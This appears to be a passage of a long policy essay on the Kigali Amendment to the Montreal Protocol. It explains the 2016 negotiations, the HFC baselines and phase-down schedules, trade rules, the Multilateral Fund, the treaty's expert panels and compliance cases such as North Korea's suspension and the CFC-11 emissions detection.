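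The four proposals would have avoided similar amounts of emissions in developed countries, between 10,000 and 12,470 million tonnes, so nearly all the difference in climate benefit depended on the dates for developing countries.

TEAP's estimates are rough. They include the cost of converting factories but not of preparing projects or strengthening government offices, and they leave out HFC-23 and the hot-climate exemption. TEAP also said that HFC consumption was hard to forecast. Saudi Arabia and six other countries asked it to estimate all conversion costs. These gaps probably do not change the ranking, since the lowest estimate for India's proposal is above the highest for any other. But TEAP estimated what the Fund would pay, and India's concern was the burden on developing economies. TEAP's figures do not include what a country saves by waiting to buy substitutes until competition has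 lowered their price and patents have expired.

### Money, and the last night in Kigali

In September 2016, a few weeks before the Kigali meeting, a group of donor governments offered $27 million to help developing countries start early, provided the parties agreed on an ambitious amendment. Nineteen philanthropic institutions added $53 million for energy efficiency, a figure Birmpili also gives. The combined $80 million was about 2 per cent of TEAP's lowest cost estimate for the cheapest proposal, so it can only have been a sign of good faith. In Kigali, developed countries made the commitment that mattered, promising "sufficient additional financial resources" without naming a sum. The EU's delegate said that for many parties this money was a condition of any agreement.

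The parties also decided which costs the Fund should cover, and India got much of what it had asked for. These costs include profits lost when HFC producers close plants and, under certain conditions, patents and research.

The dates were harder to settle. Kuwait, speaking for the developing countries, offered two baselines on the Tuesday, one for 2020 to 2022 and one for 2024 to 2026. Canada complained that it could not judge the offer without knowing which baseline each country would choose. India said it would move its own baseline forward by four years if developed countries cut their HFC use by 70 per cent by 2027 instead of 2030. Developed countries did not accept the earlier date, though the final schedule requires that cut from 2029.

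By Thursday night the contact group had broken up without reaching the main open questions, and many delegates had lost hope. But more than 40 ministers were in Kigali, so negotiators could not stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. Ministers and senior officials met in pairs on Friday morning, and a small informal group put together the final package that evening. Lawyers wrote the treaty text while others were still deciding what it should contain. Delegates first read it through in a session starting at one in the morning and adopted it at 6:54 on Saturday, 15 October.

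The package split both developed and developing countries into two groups, which the parties had never done before. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies got the later baseline and have until 2028 to freeze their HFC use. Other developing countries, including China, had to freeze theirs in 2024. India accepted a date three years earlier than it had proposed, and China accepted one that was one or two years earlier. Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia preferred 2025 but did not block the deal after asking for the meeting's report to record their view. African, island and some Latin American governments had wanted earlier dates but accepted later ones so that there would be only two groups. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, which count as developed countries under the Protocol, insisted on a more generous baseline and smaller first cuts, and must catch up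 with other developed countries by 2029. Countries with very hot climates got their exemption for certain kinds of equipment for an initial four years, but the Fund does not pay to replace the gas while the exemption lasts.

The effect on emissions of letting India start late depends on the year. Down To Earth put China's HFC consumption in 2016 at about 20 times India's in CO2e, so China's start date mattered far more then. But Purohit and colleagues project that India will produce about a fifth of global HFC emissions by 2050, not far behind China, and its later start allows more of that growth.

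### Ratification by China, India and the United States

China ratified the Kigali Amendment in June 2021 and India in September 2021. The United States, which had campaigned hardest for the amendment, followed in October 2022.

Donald Trump, who became president three months after Kigali, announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and his administration did not send the Kigali Amendment to the Senate. Congress first limited HFCs through domestic law. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which Trump signed in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill, requires an 85 per cent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036, in line with the amendment. Its main sponsors in the Senate were John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, where Honeywell makes an HFO refrigerant, and Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware, home of Chemours, which took over DuPont's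 refrigerant business.

Joe Biden then sent the amendment to the Senate, which approved it in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than the two-thirds majority it needed. Democrats and their allies held 50 seats, so at least 19 Republicans voted in favour. The US Chamber of Commerce and the main trade association for makers of cooling equipment supported ratification. American firms already had to meet the same limits at home. Ratification would protect their access to foreign markets, because the amendment eventually restricts trade in HFCs with countries outside it.

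### Great powers, firms or money

Great-power diplomacy probably started serious negotiations. China dropped its objection to using the ozone treaty for HFCs at the Sunnylands summit with the United States, and India proposed its own amendment seven months after Modi first discussed HFCs with Obama. But more than two years passed between Sunnylands and the first formal contact group, and the summit texts settled none of the dates or costs that the parties fought over in 2016. The American president's support was not needed at every stage, since Congress limited HFCs under Trump, and China and India ratified before the United States did.

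Firms' interests explain more of the American position. Companies that had invested in HFC substitutes wanted to sell them worldwide, and they kept supporting HFC limits after the presidency changed hands. Export markets also help explain why China was ready to change its position in 2013. But DuPont and Honeywell had wanted customers for their substitutes before 2013 too, while China and India were still blocking talks. Commercial interest gave the United States a reason to keep pressing but gave India no reason to agree.

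The opposing governments agreed only when they were offered money together with more time to limit their HFC use. The North American proposal already included payments from the Multilateral Fund in 2013, when India was still refusing to discuss HFCs under the ozone treaty. By October 2016, India had secured a broader list of costs that the Fund would cover and four more years than China before its HFC use had to stop growing.

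## How the Kigali Amendment sets baselines, cuts and trade rules

Much of the bargaining at Kigali was about which years would set each country's baseline and how fast its limit would fall. The agreed schedules are in Article 2J, which the amendment added to the Montreal Protocol, and in a new paragraph of Article 5, which sets later dates for developing countries. Each country has a yearly limit on the HFCs it consumes, and countries that make HFCs have a separate limit on production.

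### What counts as consumption

The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which is not the same as use. The consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), defines production as the amount a country makes, minus the amounts destroyed by methods the parties have approved and the amounts entirely used up as feedstock (raw material) for other chemicals. Recycled gas does not count as production, so a repair firm can reuse refrigerant from old machines without using up any of its country's limit.

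Suppose a country makes 20,000 tonnes of HFC-134a in a year, destroys 500 tonnes and turns 1,500 tonnes into other chemicals. Under the treaty, its production is 18,000 tonnes. If it also imports 3,000 tonnes and exports 9,000, its consumption is 12,000 tonnes, even if some of that gas is still in a warehouse at the end of the year.

Gas inside an imported product does not count toward the importing country's consumption. When a Chinese factory fills an air conditioner and ships it to Kenya, the gas counts as China's consumption, and Kenya's total rises only when it imports gas to repair the machine. Governments therefore only have to track gas that moves in bulk. But a country can keep importing machines filled with a strongly warming gas without using any of its limit, and it will then need more of that gas for years to repair them.

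Countries add up their HFCs in CO2e. For older chemicals, a government multiplies each quantity by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is zero for HFCs. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, it multiplies HFC quantities by GWP instead. The 18 HFCs on the amendment's list have GWPs from 53 to 14,800, so a limit in plain tonnes would have treated gases as equal even though one warms the climate almost 300 times as much per tonne as another. A single total also lets each government choose which gases to cut first. Unlike the Kyoto total, it contains only HFCs. HFOs, the newer refrigerants that barely warm the climate, are not on the list and do not count.

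The parties wrote the GWPs into the treaty's annexes and can change them only through an adjustment. If scientists revise a gas's GWP, the limits stay the same until the parties agree to use the new figure.

### Four baselines and four schedules

The amendment has two formulas for developed countries and two for developing countries. UNEP's *Decision XXVIII/2*, which the parties adopted with the amendment, lists the countries that use the more generous formula in each group. The table shows the limits on consumption, with each cut measured from the country's baseline.

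| | Most developed countries | Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Group 1: most developing countries, including China | Group 2: India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf monarchies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: average HFC consumption in | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Baseline: plus this share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze at baseline | None | None | 2024 | 2028 |
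| Cuts | 10% from 2019 | 5% from 2020 | 10% from 2029 | 10% from 2032 |
| | 40% from 2024 | 35% from 2025 | 30% from 2035 | 20% from 2037 |
| | 70% from 2029 | 70% from 2029 | 50% from 2040 | 30% from 2042 |
| | 80% from 2034 | 80% from 2034 | 80% from 2045 | 85% from 2047 |
| | 85% from 2036 | 85% from 2036 | | |

Countries that make HFCs must cut production by the same percentages and on the same dates as consumption, from a baseline that uses their production figures. Without a production limit, a country could meet its consumption limit while its factories made as much as before for export. Two countries can transfer production allowances if their combined total stays within the limits. Countries cannot trade consumption allowances for HFCs, but members of a regional body such as the European Union can meet their limits jointly.

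Developing countries make most of their cuts late. Group 2 countries may still consume 70 per cent of their baseline in 2046 but must cut to 15 per cent in 2047. A drop of that size is only realistic if firms start changing their equipment well before the deadline, but the schedule sets no intermediate limit between 2042 and 2047.

The parties can change these dates more easily than they set them. Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can tighten the schedule through an adjustment. They also left room to loosen it. According to UNEP's text of the decision, TEAP, the Protocol's technology panel, is to review the technology four or five years before 2028. The parties can then consider giving Group 2 two more years before the freeze if HFC use in certain sectors has grown beyond a threshold, which the decision does not specify.

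### Why baselines include HCFCs, and how they reward growth

Many developing countries were still replacing HCFCs with HFCs when the parties agreed the amendment. If baselines had counted only HFCs, a country that was slow to switch would have had a small allowance just as its factories began to need more HFCs. Each formula therefore adds part of the country's HCFC baseline, which the Protocol already uses to measure HCFC cuts. A developing country's HCFC baseline is its average HCFC consumption in 2009 and 2010. A developed country's is its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption, which is why the amendment also gives GWPs for CFCs.

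IISD reported that the EU's delegate at Kigali said the 65 per cent share was meant to help developing countries comply. The figure also matches the HCFC timetable, under which developing countries could still consume up to 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline in 2020 to 2022, Group 1's baseline years. Adding that share to the HFC baseline gives a country room to replace its remaining HCFCs with HFCs.

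Group 2 countries get a more generous baseline. They add the same 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline, but their baseline years are 2024 to 2026, when the HCFC limit averages only about 43 per cent because it fell to 32.5 per cent in 2025. A firm that switched from HCFCs to HFCs in 2025 can therefore be counted twice, in the HFC average and in the HCFC share. Among developed countries, Russia's group had a similar advantage. The HCFC limit in 2011 to 2013 was 25 per cent, and Russia's group adds the full 25 per cent, while other developed countries add only 15 per cent.

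Developed countries could not influence their HFC average, because the years it covers, 2011 to 2013, had already passed when they agreed to use them. Developing countries agreed to baseline years that were still four to ten years away. For each extra tonne of HFCs (in CO2e) that a Group 1 country consumed in 2021, its baseline rose by a third of a tonne, which adds up to about 5.5 tonnes of extra allowance from 2024 to 2044.

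This gives a government a reason to let HFC use grow, or even to let importers stockpile gas, until the baseline years are over. But firms have to pay for gas they do not need, and the Multilateral Fund will not pay to convert factory capacity that a Group 1 country added after 1 January 2020, or a Group 2 country after 1 January 2024, so a country that built HFC factories to raise its baseline would have to convert them at its own expense.

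The baseline figures also come from governments, usually after they ratify. Papua New Guinea ratified in November 2024, and its HFC figures for 2020 to 2022 were due the following May. According to UNEP, some parties have reported figures after ratifying that differed from those they had sent before, so its staff asked five parties in this position whether their HFC data were still correct. In 2026 six recent ratifiers had yet to send any baseline data, according to a later UNEP compliance report. A revised figure may reflect better records, but governments have an incentive to report higher past consumption.

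### One developing country's limit

If a Group 1 country's HFC consumption averaged 10 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2e in 2020 to 2022 and its HCFC baseline is 4 Mt, its HFC baseline is 10 + 0.65 × 4 = 12.6 Mt. The 2024 freeze therefore lets it consume 26 per cent more than it did on average in those years. The HCFC share matters even more for a country that had barely started to use HFCs. A country with average HFC consumption of 1 Mt and the same HCFC baseline would have an HFC baseline of 3.6 Mt, more than three times what it was using.

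The amount of cooling a limit allows depends on the gas used. R-410A, the common air-conditioning blend of HFC-32 and HFC-125, has a GWP of about 2,090, while HFC-32 alone has a GWP of 675. Dividing each limit by a gas's GWP gives the quantity the country could consume if it used only that gas.

| From | Limit (Mt CO2e) | If all R-410A (tonnes) | If all HFC-32 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.60 | 6,000 | 18,700 |
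| 2029 | 11.34 | 5,400 | 16,800 |
| 2035 | 8.82 | 4,200 | 13,100 |
| 2040 | 6.30 | 3,000 | 9,300 |
| 2045 | 2.52 | 1,200 | 3,700 |

If the country consumed 6,000 tonnes of R-410A in 2024 and kept using that gas, it would have to halve the amount by 2040. If it switched entirely to HFC-32 and needed the same weight of gas, its consumption would fall to about 4 Mt CO2-equivalent, well below the 2040 limit. It could use 50% more gas than that and still comply. So for its first two decades under the limits, the country could switch gases instead of cutting cooling.

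From 2045, using only HFC-32 would put the country over its limit. The limit would then allow only 3,700 tonnes of HFC-32, so more than a third of the 6,000 tonnes would have to be a refrigerant such as propane or an HFO, which adds little or nothing to the total. A country that converts all its factories to HFC-32 in the 2020s may have to convert some of them again.

Switching gases also depends on safety standards that the ozone treaty does not control. HFC-32 is mildly flammable and propane is highly flammable, so manufacturers need standards that allow them. Other bodies write those standards, and the parties could only recognise in their decision that they needed updating. The HFC limit also does not cover the electricity that machines use, which UNEP points out causes more emissions than leaking refrigerant over the life of many cooling systems. A country could therefore meet its limit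 with inefficient machines and lose part of the climate benefit.

### Licences for imports and exports

Most countries make no HFCs, so their consumption is their imports minus their exports, and limiting it depends on accurate trade figures. Article 4B requires each party to license imports and exports of HFCs, including used and recycled gas. Parties had to do this by 1 January 2019 or three months after the amendment took effect for them, whichever was later, though developing countries that were not ready could wait until 2021. With a licensing system, a government can track how much gas is coming in and refuse further shipments once importers have used up the national limit.

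Licences also let governments check their trade records against each other. If an exporter reports selling 500 tonnes to a country that has recorded only 300 in imports, someone has made a mistake or smuggled the rest. OzonAction, a UNEP programme that helps developing countries comply, runs an online system called iPIC where officials can check shipments with one another. It is voluntary, and 112 countries and the EU use it. Officials have few exporting governments to ask, because UNEP counted only 44 parties that reported exports of controlled chemicals in 2023.

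### Destroying HFC-23

HFC-23, the waste gas from making HCFC-22, has the highest GWP on the list. Since 1 January 2020, parties to the amendment that make HCFCs or HFCs have had to destroy the HFC-23 from each plant "to the extent practicable", by approved methods and in the year it is generated. The yearly emissions they report for each plant must include leaks, vents and whatever escapes from the destruction equipment. Developing countries get no extra time to meet this duty, so China and India have had to meet the same standard as developed countries since the amendment began to bind them.

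The duty to destroy HFC-23 emissions sets no numerical limit. At Kigali, delegates discussed limiting emissions to 0.1 per cent of a production line's output by weight. IISD reports that Belarus doubted whether plants could measure emissions that precisely, and that Saudi Arabia worried about the cost of a proposal for zero emissions from vents. The United States proposed the wording that requires destruction "to the extent practicable". This makes it hard to show that a particular plant has broken the rule, and compliance so far looks poor. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) estimated from air measurements that emissions in 2023 were still five times what governments had reported for 2021.

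### The exemption for hot countries

Because of doubts about substitutes in very hot weather, *Approaches to Structuring a High Ambient Temperature Exemption*, a paper by the American climate policy group C2ES, set out ways to design a temporary exemption.

Under the version the parties adopted, a country qualifies for the exemption if its average daily high is above 35 degrees Celsius in at least two months a year, averaged over ten years. The decision lists 34 such countries, including nine of the ten in Group 2. The tenth, India, has the later dates but not the exemption. Many African countries in Group 1 are also on the list, though they do not have the later dates.

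The exemption covers three kinds of air conditioner: systems with several indoor units, split systems that use ducts, and large ducted units for commercial buildings. It does not cover refrigerators or cars. A government must notify the secretariat a year before its freeze begins and renew the exemption every four years. It reports the exempt gas separately and, under UNEP's reporting instructions (*Appendix III*), may include only imports for use in these machines within the country. TEAP reviews every four years whether suitable alternatives have become available.

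Exempt gas does not count toward a country's limit, so a large country that used the exemption heavily could add a lot of consumption. The short equipment list, the regular reviews and the loss of Multilateral Fund money for exempt gas make that less likely.

### The ban on trade with countries outside the amendment

From 1 January 2033, countries that have ratified the amendment may not trade HFCs with countries that have not. This ban applies even to trade with members of the Montreal Protocol that have not ratified the amendment, because Article 4 treats any state that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical. Countries that ratify and then exceed their limits go through the Protocol's compliance procedure instead of facing this ban.

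The trade ban needed 70 ratifications to start on time. UNEP's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) listed 169 by the end of October 2025, and by July 2026 only 25 parties to the Protocol had not joined the amendment. At Kigali, China's delegate understood that the ban would start five years after the limits took effect for developing countries, and India and the United States agreed. On that reading, it would start in 2033, five years after Group 2's freeze in 2028.

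The original Protocol had the same kind of rule for CFCs, banning imports from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Without such a rule, a chemical company could escape the limits by moving its factory to a country outside the treaty and selling the gas back to members, with no benefit to the atmosphere. The ban also makes it harder for a country that has to import its refrigerants to stay outside the treaty.

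The trade ban's main weakness is that it covers only gas in bulk. The parties also agreed to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs from non-parties, but Article 4 has no such provision for HFCs. After 2033 a country outside the amendment could still make its own HFCs, put them into air conditioners and sell those to members. The ban would badly hurt a small importing country but do much less harm to a large country with its own chemical and appliance industries, even though the large country's HFC use matters far more to the climate.

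The parties can also lift the trade ban for a country that has not joined the amendment if they find that it meets the limits and it has submitted data showing this. This is sensible because the aim is to control HFCs.

Before 2033, selling HFCs to non-parties carries at most a milder penalty. Under Article 3, an exporter may not subtract sales to non-parties when it calculates its consumption, so each tonne it sells them counts against its own limit. But the broad definition of a non-party applies only "for the purposes of" Article 4, so it is unclear whether the penalty covers HFC sales to a country that belongs to the Protocol but has not ratified the amendment.

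### Whether trade bans make joining pay

Environmental treaties have a free-rider problem because a country that stays out saves the cost of cutting and still benefits from everyone else's cuts. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol overcome this by making it costly to stay out once enough other countries had joined.

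Suppose, as a simplified example, that all countries are alike. Joining costs each one $2 million a year, net of the benefit from its own cuts, and each gains $10 million a year from trade in the chemical, spread evenly over all the others. Without a trade ban, no country joins, because staying out costs nothing. Now suppose members may not trade with outsiders. If 40 per cent of countries are members, a country that stays out loses $4 million in trade with members, while one that joins pays the $2 million and loses $6 million in trade with outsiders, so it does better to stay out. If 87 per cent are members, roughly the share that has ratified Kigali, staying out costs $8.7 million and joining costs $3.3 million. The two costs are equal at 60 per cent membership. Above that, every remaining country gains by joining, and below it membership tends to collapse.

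A treaty might therefore delay its trade ban until a minimum number of countries have ratified. Seventy countries were only about 36 per cent of the parties in 2016, which would be too few in the example. But real countries differ in size, and the ban's effect depends on the members' share of trade. Seventy ratifiers that included the main producers would be enough to put pressure on the rest.

The threat of a trade ban also has to be believable, because members lose sales when they enforce it. Barrett argues that the ban also benefits members because it stops their own industries from losing business to producers outside the treaty. This works better for a chemical that a few firms make than for a gas like carbon dioxide, which is a by-product of making almost everything that countries trade.

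It is hard to show how much the bans achieved, because countries had other reasons to join at about the same time. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, soon after the import ban on CFCs began, which fits Barrett's argument. But the parties had also created the Multilateral Fund in 1990, after both countries had asked for money, and substitutes were becoming easier to buy. A ban and a fund may work best together, since the fund helps countries pay for joining and the ban makes it more expensive to stay out.

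Most countries ratified the amendment years before its ban on HFC trade with non-parties was due to start in 2033, so the ban can have influenced them only through their expectations. American companies wanted to keep their access to foreign markets, which helped to win the Senate vote. Small countries with no HFC producers had reason to worry about their supplies, but they could also get money from the Multilateral Fund by ratifying. These reasons don't explain why China and India dropped their opposition, because they make their own HFCs and the ban covers only bulk gas, not the air conditioners they export. Limits on HFCs in the countries that buy those air conditioners were a more direct threat.

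Trade lawyers also object that the ban may conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which generally forbid a government to treat the same product differently depending on the country it comes from. The rules allow exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve natural resources, and the ban is easier to defend on those grounds because it exempts countries that meet the limits without ratifying. No government has brought a WTO case against the ozone treaty's trade bans, and since nearly every country has joined the treaty, few remain outside it to complain.

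## How HFC control uses the ozone treaty's fund, expert panels and compliance procedure

A trade ban can push countries to join the Kigali Amendment, but members also need money to convert factories, advice on substitutes and a way to deal with countries that miss their limits. The Montreal Protocol already had a fund, expert panels and a compliance procedure. At Kigali the parties extended all three to HFCs without creating a new institution.

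### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

The Multilateral Fund pays only the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, so it does not cover anything a firm would have bought anyway. Suppose a factory that makes shop refrigerators spends $900,000 to switch from HFC-134a to propane, and $200,000 of that buys extra capacity. The Fund excludes the extra capacity, which leaves $700,000. If a company from a developed country owns a quarter of the factory, the Fund deducts that share too and pays $525,000. It may add money for more expensive parts in the early months, minus any savings. Cost-effectiveness thresholds also cap what the Fund will pay per kilogram of gas avoided, and the firm pays anything above the cap.

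Donors and recipients decide together which costs the Fund covers. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026) explains that the Fund's Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and that the two groups take turns supplying the chair. The committee works by consensus, and any vote requires a majority on each side, so neither donors nor recipients can set conditions or award money alone. Each donor's share follows an adjusted version of the scale for UN dues, so every three years the parties mostly argue about the total contribution.

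A government that wants money to cut HFC use first writes a national plan, called a Kigali implementation plan, with the help of a UN agency or the World Bank. The plan sets out which sectors will make cuts and when. The Fund's staff in Montreal check the costs and negotiate them with the agency, and the Executive Committee approves the plan and a total sum. The agency receives the money in instalments. Before each new instalment, the government has to show that it stayed within the limits it agreed with the committee. By November 2026 the Fund had approved 91 first-stage plans, according to a UNEP official's speech reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

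In 2016 the parties adapted the Fund's rules to HFCs. Besides closed plants, patents and research, the Fund can cover introducing flammable gases safely, training technicians and customs officers, and buying tools for repair workshops. Many firms had already used its money to switch from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs and now had to switch again. The parties agreed to treat these firms like those converting for the first time. A factory that switches to an HFC with a weaker warming effect with the Fund's help, because nothing better is available, can also claim again if its country needs another conversion to make the last cuts. Factories that adopt HFC-32 could qualify.

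Paying twice is fair to firms that chose HFCs when the Protocol did nothing to discourage them. But it also makes the intermediate step cheaper, which gives owners less reason to go straight to propane.

The parties also asked the Executive Committee to work out how the Fund could help maintain or improve the energy efficiency of equipment being switched to a different gas. The Fund can now pay for electricity savings, which the treaty does not require.

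The rule on incremental costs works less well for small countries. A country that makes no appliances has no factory to convert, but it still has to train technicians and customs officers, and those costs hardly fall when it uses less gas. At the parties' working group in July 2026, Cuba warned that such countries already had too little money for their first plans, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

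### How a panel's finding becomes a decision

The Protocol has three assessment panels, one on the science of the ozone layer, one on environmental effects and one, called TEAP, on technology and economics. TEAP has 19 members and more than 150 volunteer experts in five committees, which cover refrigeration, foams, fire suppression, medical and chemical uses, and the fumigant methyl bromide. Governments nominate candidates, and the yearly meeting of the parties endorses the committees' co-chairs for up to four years at a time. The experts come from industry, universities and government. Some have worked for firms that sell the equipment, which gives them useful knowledge but leaves them open to suspicion. Kuwait warned in November 2025 of conflicts of interest and bias in the task force that estimates the Fund's needs.

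The panels assess the whole field every four years and answer requests from the parties in between. In November 2025, for example, the parties asked TEAP to estimate how much money the Fund would need for 2027 to 2029. Their instructions, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), required TEAP to cost the commitments in approved national plans, use figures from past projects as well as the Fund's own thresholds, and publish its calculations.

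TEAP published its funding estimates in May 2026, and delegates questioned its experts in July. Donors objected that it had measured cuts from countries' baselines instead of their actual consumption, which makes the cuts look larger and more expensive. The United States called its scenarios "maximalist". Developing countries said it had left out costs they would have to bear. TEAP conceded that it was optimistic to assume that all 19 developing countries still outside the amendment would join. The parties then asked it to calculate alternative scenarios, and in November they agreed on little more than half its lowest estimate.

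TEAP's estimate let delegates see which assumption produced which figure, so Canada, Cuba and the United States could argue about the same calculation. The estimate clearly did not decide the sum.

### From reported data to a plan of action

A compliance case normally begins with a country's own figures. By 30 September each year, every party must report what it made, imported and exported the year before. In 2025, 170 of the 198 parties met the deadline and 194 had reported a month later, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the Protocol's staff in Nairobi. The Secretariat compares the figures with each country's limit and reports any excess to the Implementation Committee, made up of ten parties, two from each UN region. A government can also report its own difficulties or raise another government's conduct.

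The committee asks for an explanation and, if a country has broken its limit, for a plan of action with dated targets. It can only recommend measures to the meeting of the parties, which can offer help (item A on its list of measures), issue a formal caution (item B) or suspend the country's rights under the treaty (item C). A country that cooperates on its plan keeps its good standing and its access to the Fund.

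By 2025 HFC cases had begun to reach the compliance procedure. Mali reported 2024 HFC consumption of 1.77 million tonnes of CO2e, more than four times its limit of 0.40 million. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines used 45,975 tonnes against a limit of 25,280, and offered a plan to comply by 2035. The parties thought that too slow. They asked for a new plan once the Fund had approved the country's HFC programme, and cautioned the country that exporters might otherwise have to stop supplying it with HFCs.

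Mali's case may be partly due to a mistake in its baseline, since its government said it intended to ask for a correction. In November 2025 the parties corrected the figures of 11 countries, which raised the baselines of nine. Nigeria's recorded average HFC consumption for 2020 to 2022 rose from 9.5 to 19.3 million tonnes, which doubled the part of its limit that depends on HFCs. Governments have to justify corrections with evidence, and Brazil's correction lowered its baseline, but countries already over their limits have the strongest incentive to report higher past consumption.

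The compliance procedure is slow even when it works. Libya gave the parties a plan on HCFCs in 2015, and they closed its case in 2025.

### The suspension of North Korea's trade rights

North Korea went through every stage of the compliance procedure. It reported making and using more HCFCs in 2019 than its limits allowed, and in 2020 the parties accepted its plan to return to compliance by 2023. It promised to make none in 2023 and to use no more than 33.2 tonnes, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, but it reported making 24.8 tonnes and using 57.8.

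The Implementation Committee asked North Korea for explanations or a new plan in five recommendations and received neither. The parties cautioned North Korea in 2020, 2023 and 2024 that they might cut off its supply of HCFCs. In November 2025 they suspended its right to trade in HCFCs with other parties until its reported data show that it is back within its limits. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) describes this as the first suspension of its kind under the Protocol. North Korea had sent no delegation, and the parties took the decision with no real debate.

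By then the excess was small. In 2024 North Korea consumed 51.4 tonnes against a limit of 50.7, and produced 21.6 tonnes against a limit of 17.9. The parties seem to have acted at least as much because it failed to answer as because of the tonnage. Imports supplied the difference between consumption and production, about 58 per cent of the total. If exporters obey the suspension, North Korea's consumption should fall far below the limit. The suspension will not reduce domestic production, where the excess was larger.

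The case shows that the parties will use the last item on their list. But North Korea is isolated, already under UN sanctions and a minor user of HCFCs, so the case is weak evidence that the parties would do the same to a large country.

### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

North Korea reported its own breach, but the procedure is much less useful when a country's figures are wrong, as the parties learned from CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Countries had agreed to stop making it for nearly all uses by 2010, and reported production was close to zero. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that since 2012 its concentration in the air had been falling only about half as fast as in the decade before. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, but those leaks should shrink over time, and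 the team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a northern source. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 also rose together with other industrial gases in a way that suggested the emissions came from eastern Asia.

A second team used two stations much closer to the source, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which sample the air many times a day. Readings jump above the background level when the wind blows from a place that is emitting the gas. Scientists can use weather models to trace the air back and work out which region would produce jumps of that size at those times. In 2019 the team estimated that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012,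 mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces, which accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The team found no increase elsewhere, but large parts of the world had no stations that could have detected one.

Foam makers in China had meanwhile told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. The parties asked their panels to investigate. TEAP concluded that leaks from old equipment could not explain the rise and that someone was probably making the gas again for foam. The Chinese government inspected foam factories and their suppliers and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before 2013.

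The parties never formally found China in breach, so the compliance procedure contributed little to this success. Scientists outside the procedure detected the gas, and the Chinese government had the means and a strong reason to stop it.

HFC-23 has proved harder to deal with. The panels estimate that emissions of this by-product in 2023 were 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than they could explain, equal to roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of CO2e. The science panel attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the gap to eastern China. In November 2025 one delegation proposed asking the panels for more detail on that region, but the parties argued about naming it and removed the reference. China's delegates said that they were working with scientists to find the sources, and asked why other countries were not checking their own emissions. A year later, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties encouraged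 countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis. At every annual meeting since 2023, they had asked the panels to study HFC-23.

One likely reason for the difference is that the Chinese government could treat the CFC-11 emissions as a crime by small firms, whereas HFC-23 comes from legal plants whose emissions the government itself reports. An investigation of HFC-23 may therefore show that the government's own figures are wrong.

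More monitoring stations would help, and experts have identified ten possible sites in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam have offered to host one. But in July 2026 Saudi Arabia and India insisted that stations must be voluntary and must not be used for policing or enforcement, and Iran asked whether neighbours within a station's range would have to agree to it. In November the parties failed to reach a decision on the stations, partly because they disagreed about arrangements for host countries. These objections matter because independent measurement is the best check on what governments report, and the compliance procedure has no inspectors of its own.

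### What a new HFC treaty would have had to build

The parties built these institutions gradually after adopting the Protocol in 1987. They created the Fund in 1990. The Protocol required them to approve a compliance procedure at their first meeting, in 1989, but they did not settle on one until 1992. They added import and export licences in 1997. The Executive Committee spent decades working out what counts as an incremental cost, and the Implementation Committee learned from dozens of cases when to help a country and when to warn it.

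At that pace, a separate HFC treaty adopted in 2016 would have had a fund by 2019 and a compliance procedure by 2021, both before the first limits on developing countries in 2024. Using the ozone treaty therefore helped less by saving time than by leaving governments less to negotiate. Under a new treaty, they would have had to agree on who sits on the fund's board, which costs it pays and what happens to countries that fall short, on top of the dates and baselines they negotiated through the night in Kigali. Developing countries would also have had to accept limits while relying on a fund that did not yet exist. India and others bargained hard over the Multilateral Fund's rules, but they had seen it pay for more than twenty years.

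### The strain on the ozone regime

HFC control has added work for a small staff and many volunteers. Of the nine compliance decisions that the parties took in November 2025, six concerned HFCs. The Implementation Committee's meetings now last two days instead of one. TEAP's experts write up to 18 reports a year without pay, and those from developed countries often struggle to get their governments to cover their travel. One delegate in 2025 wondered whether the regime was heading for "collective burnout". HFCs are only part of the workload, since the panels also deal with other issues, such as fire-fighting gases for aircraft and leaks of chemicals used as raw materials.

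The Ozone Secretariat and the parties' meetings depend on a separate trust fund, which is also short of money. Its budget for 2026 is about $5.9 million. The fund must keep 15 per cent of a year's budget in reserve, and the secretariat projects that the reserve will fall below that level by 2031 if nothing changes. Australia traced the problem to frozen contributions, unpaid dues and spending outside the budget, none of which has much to do with HFCs.

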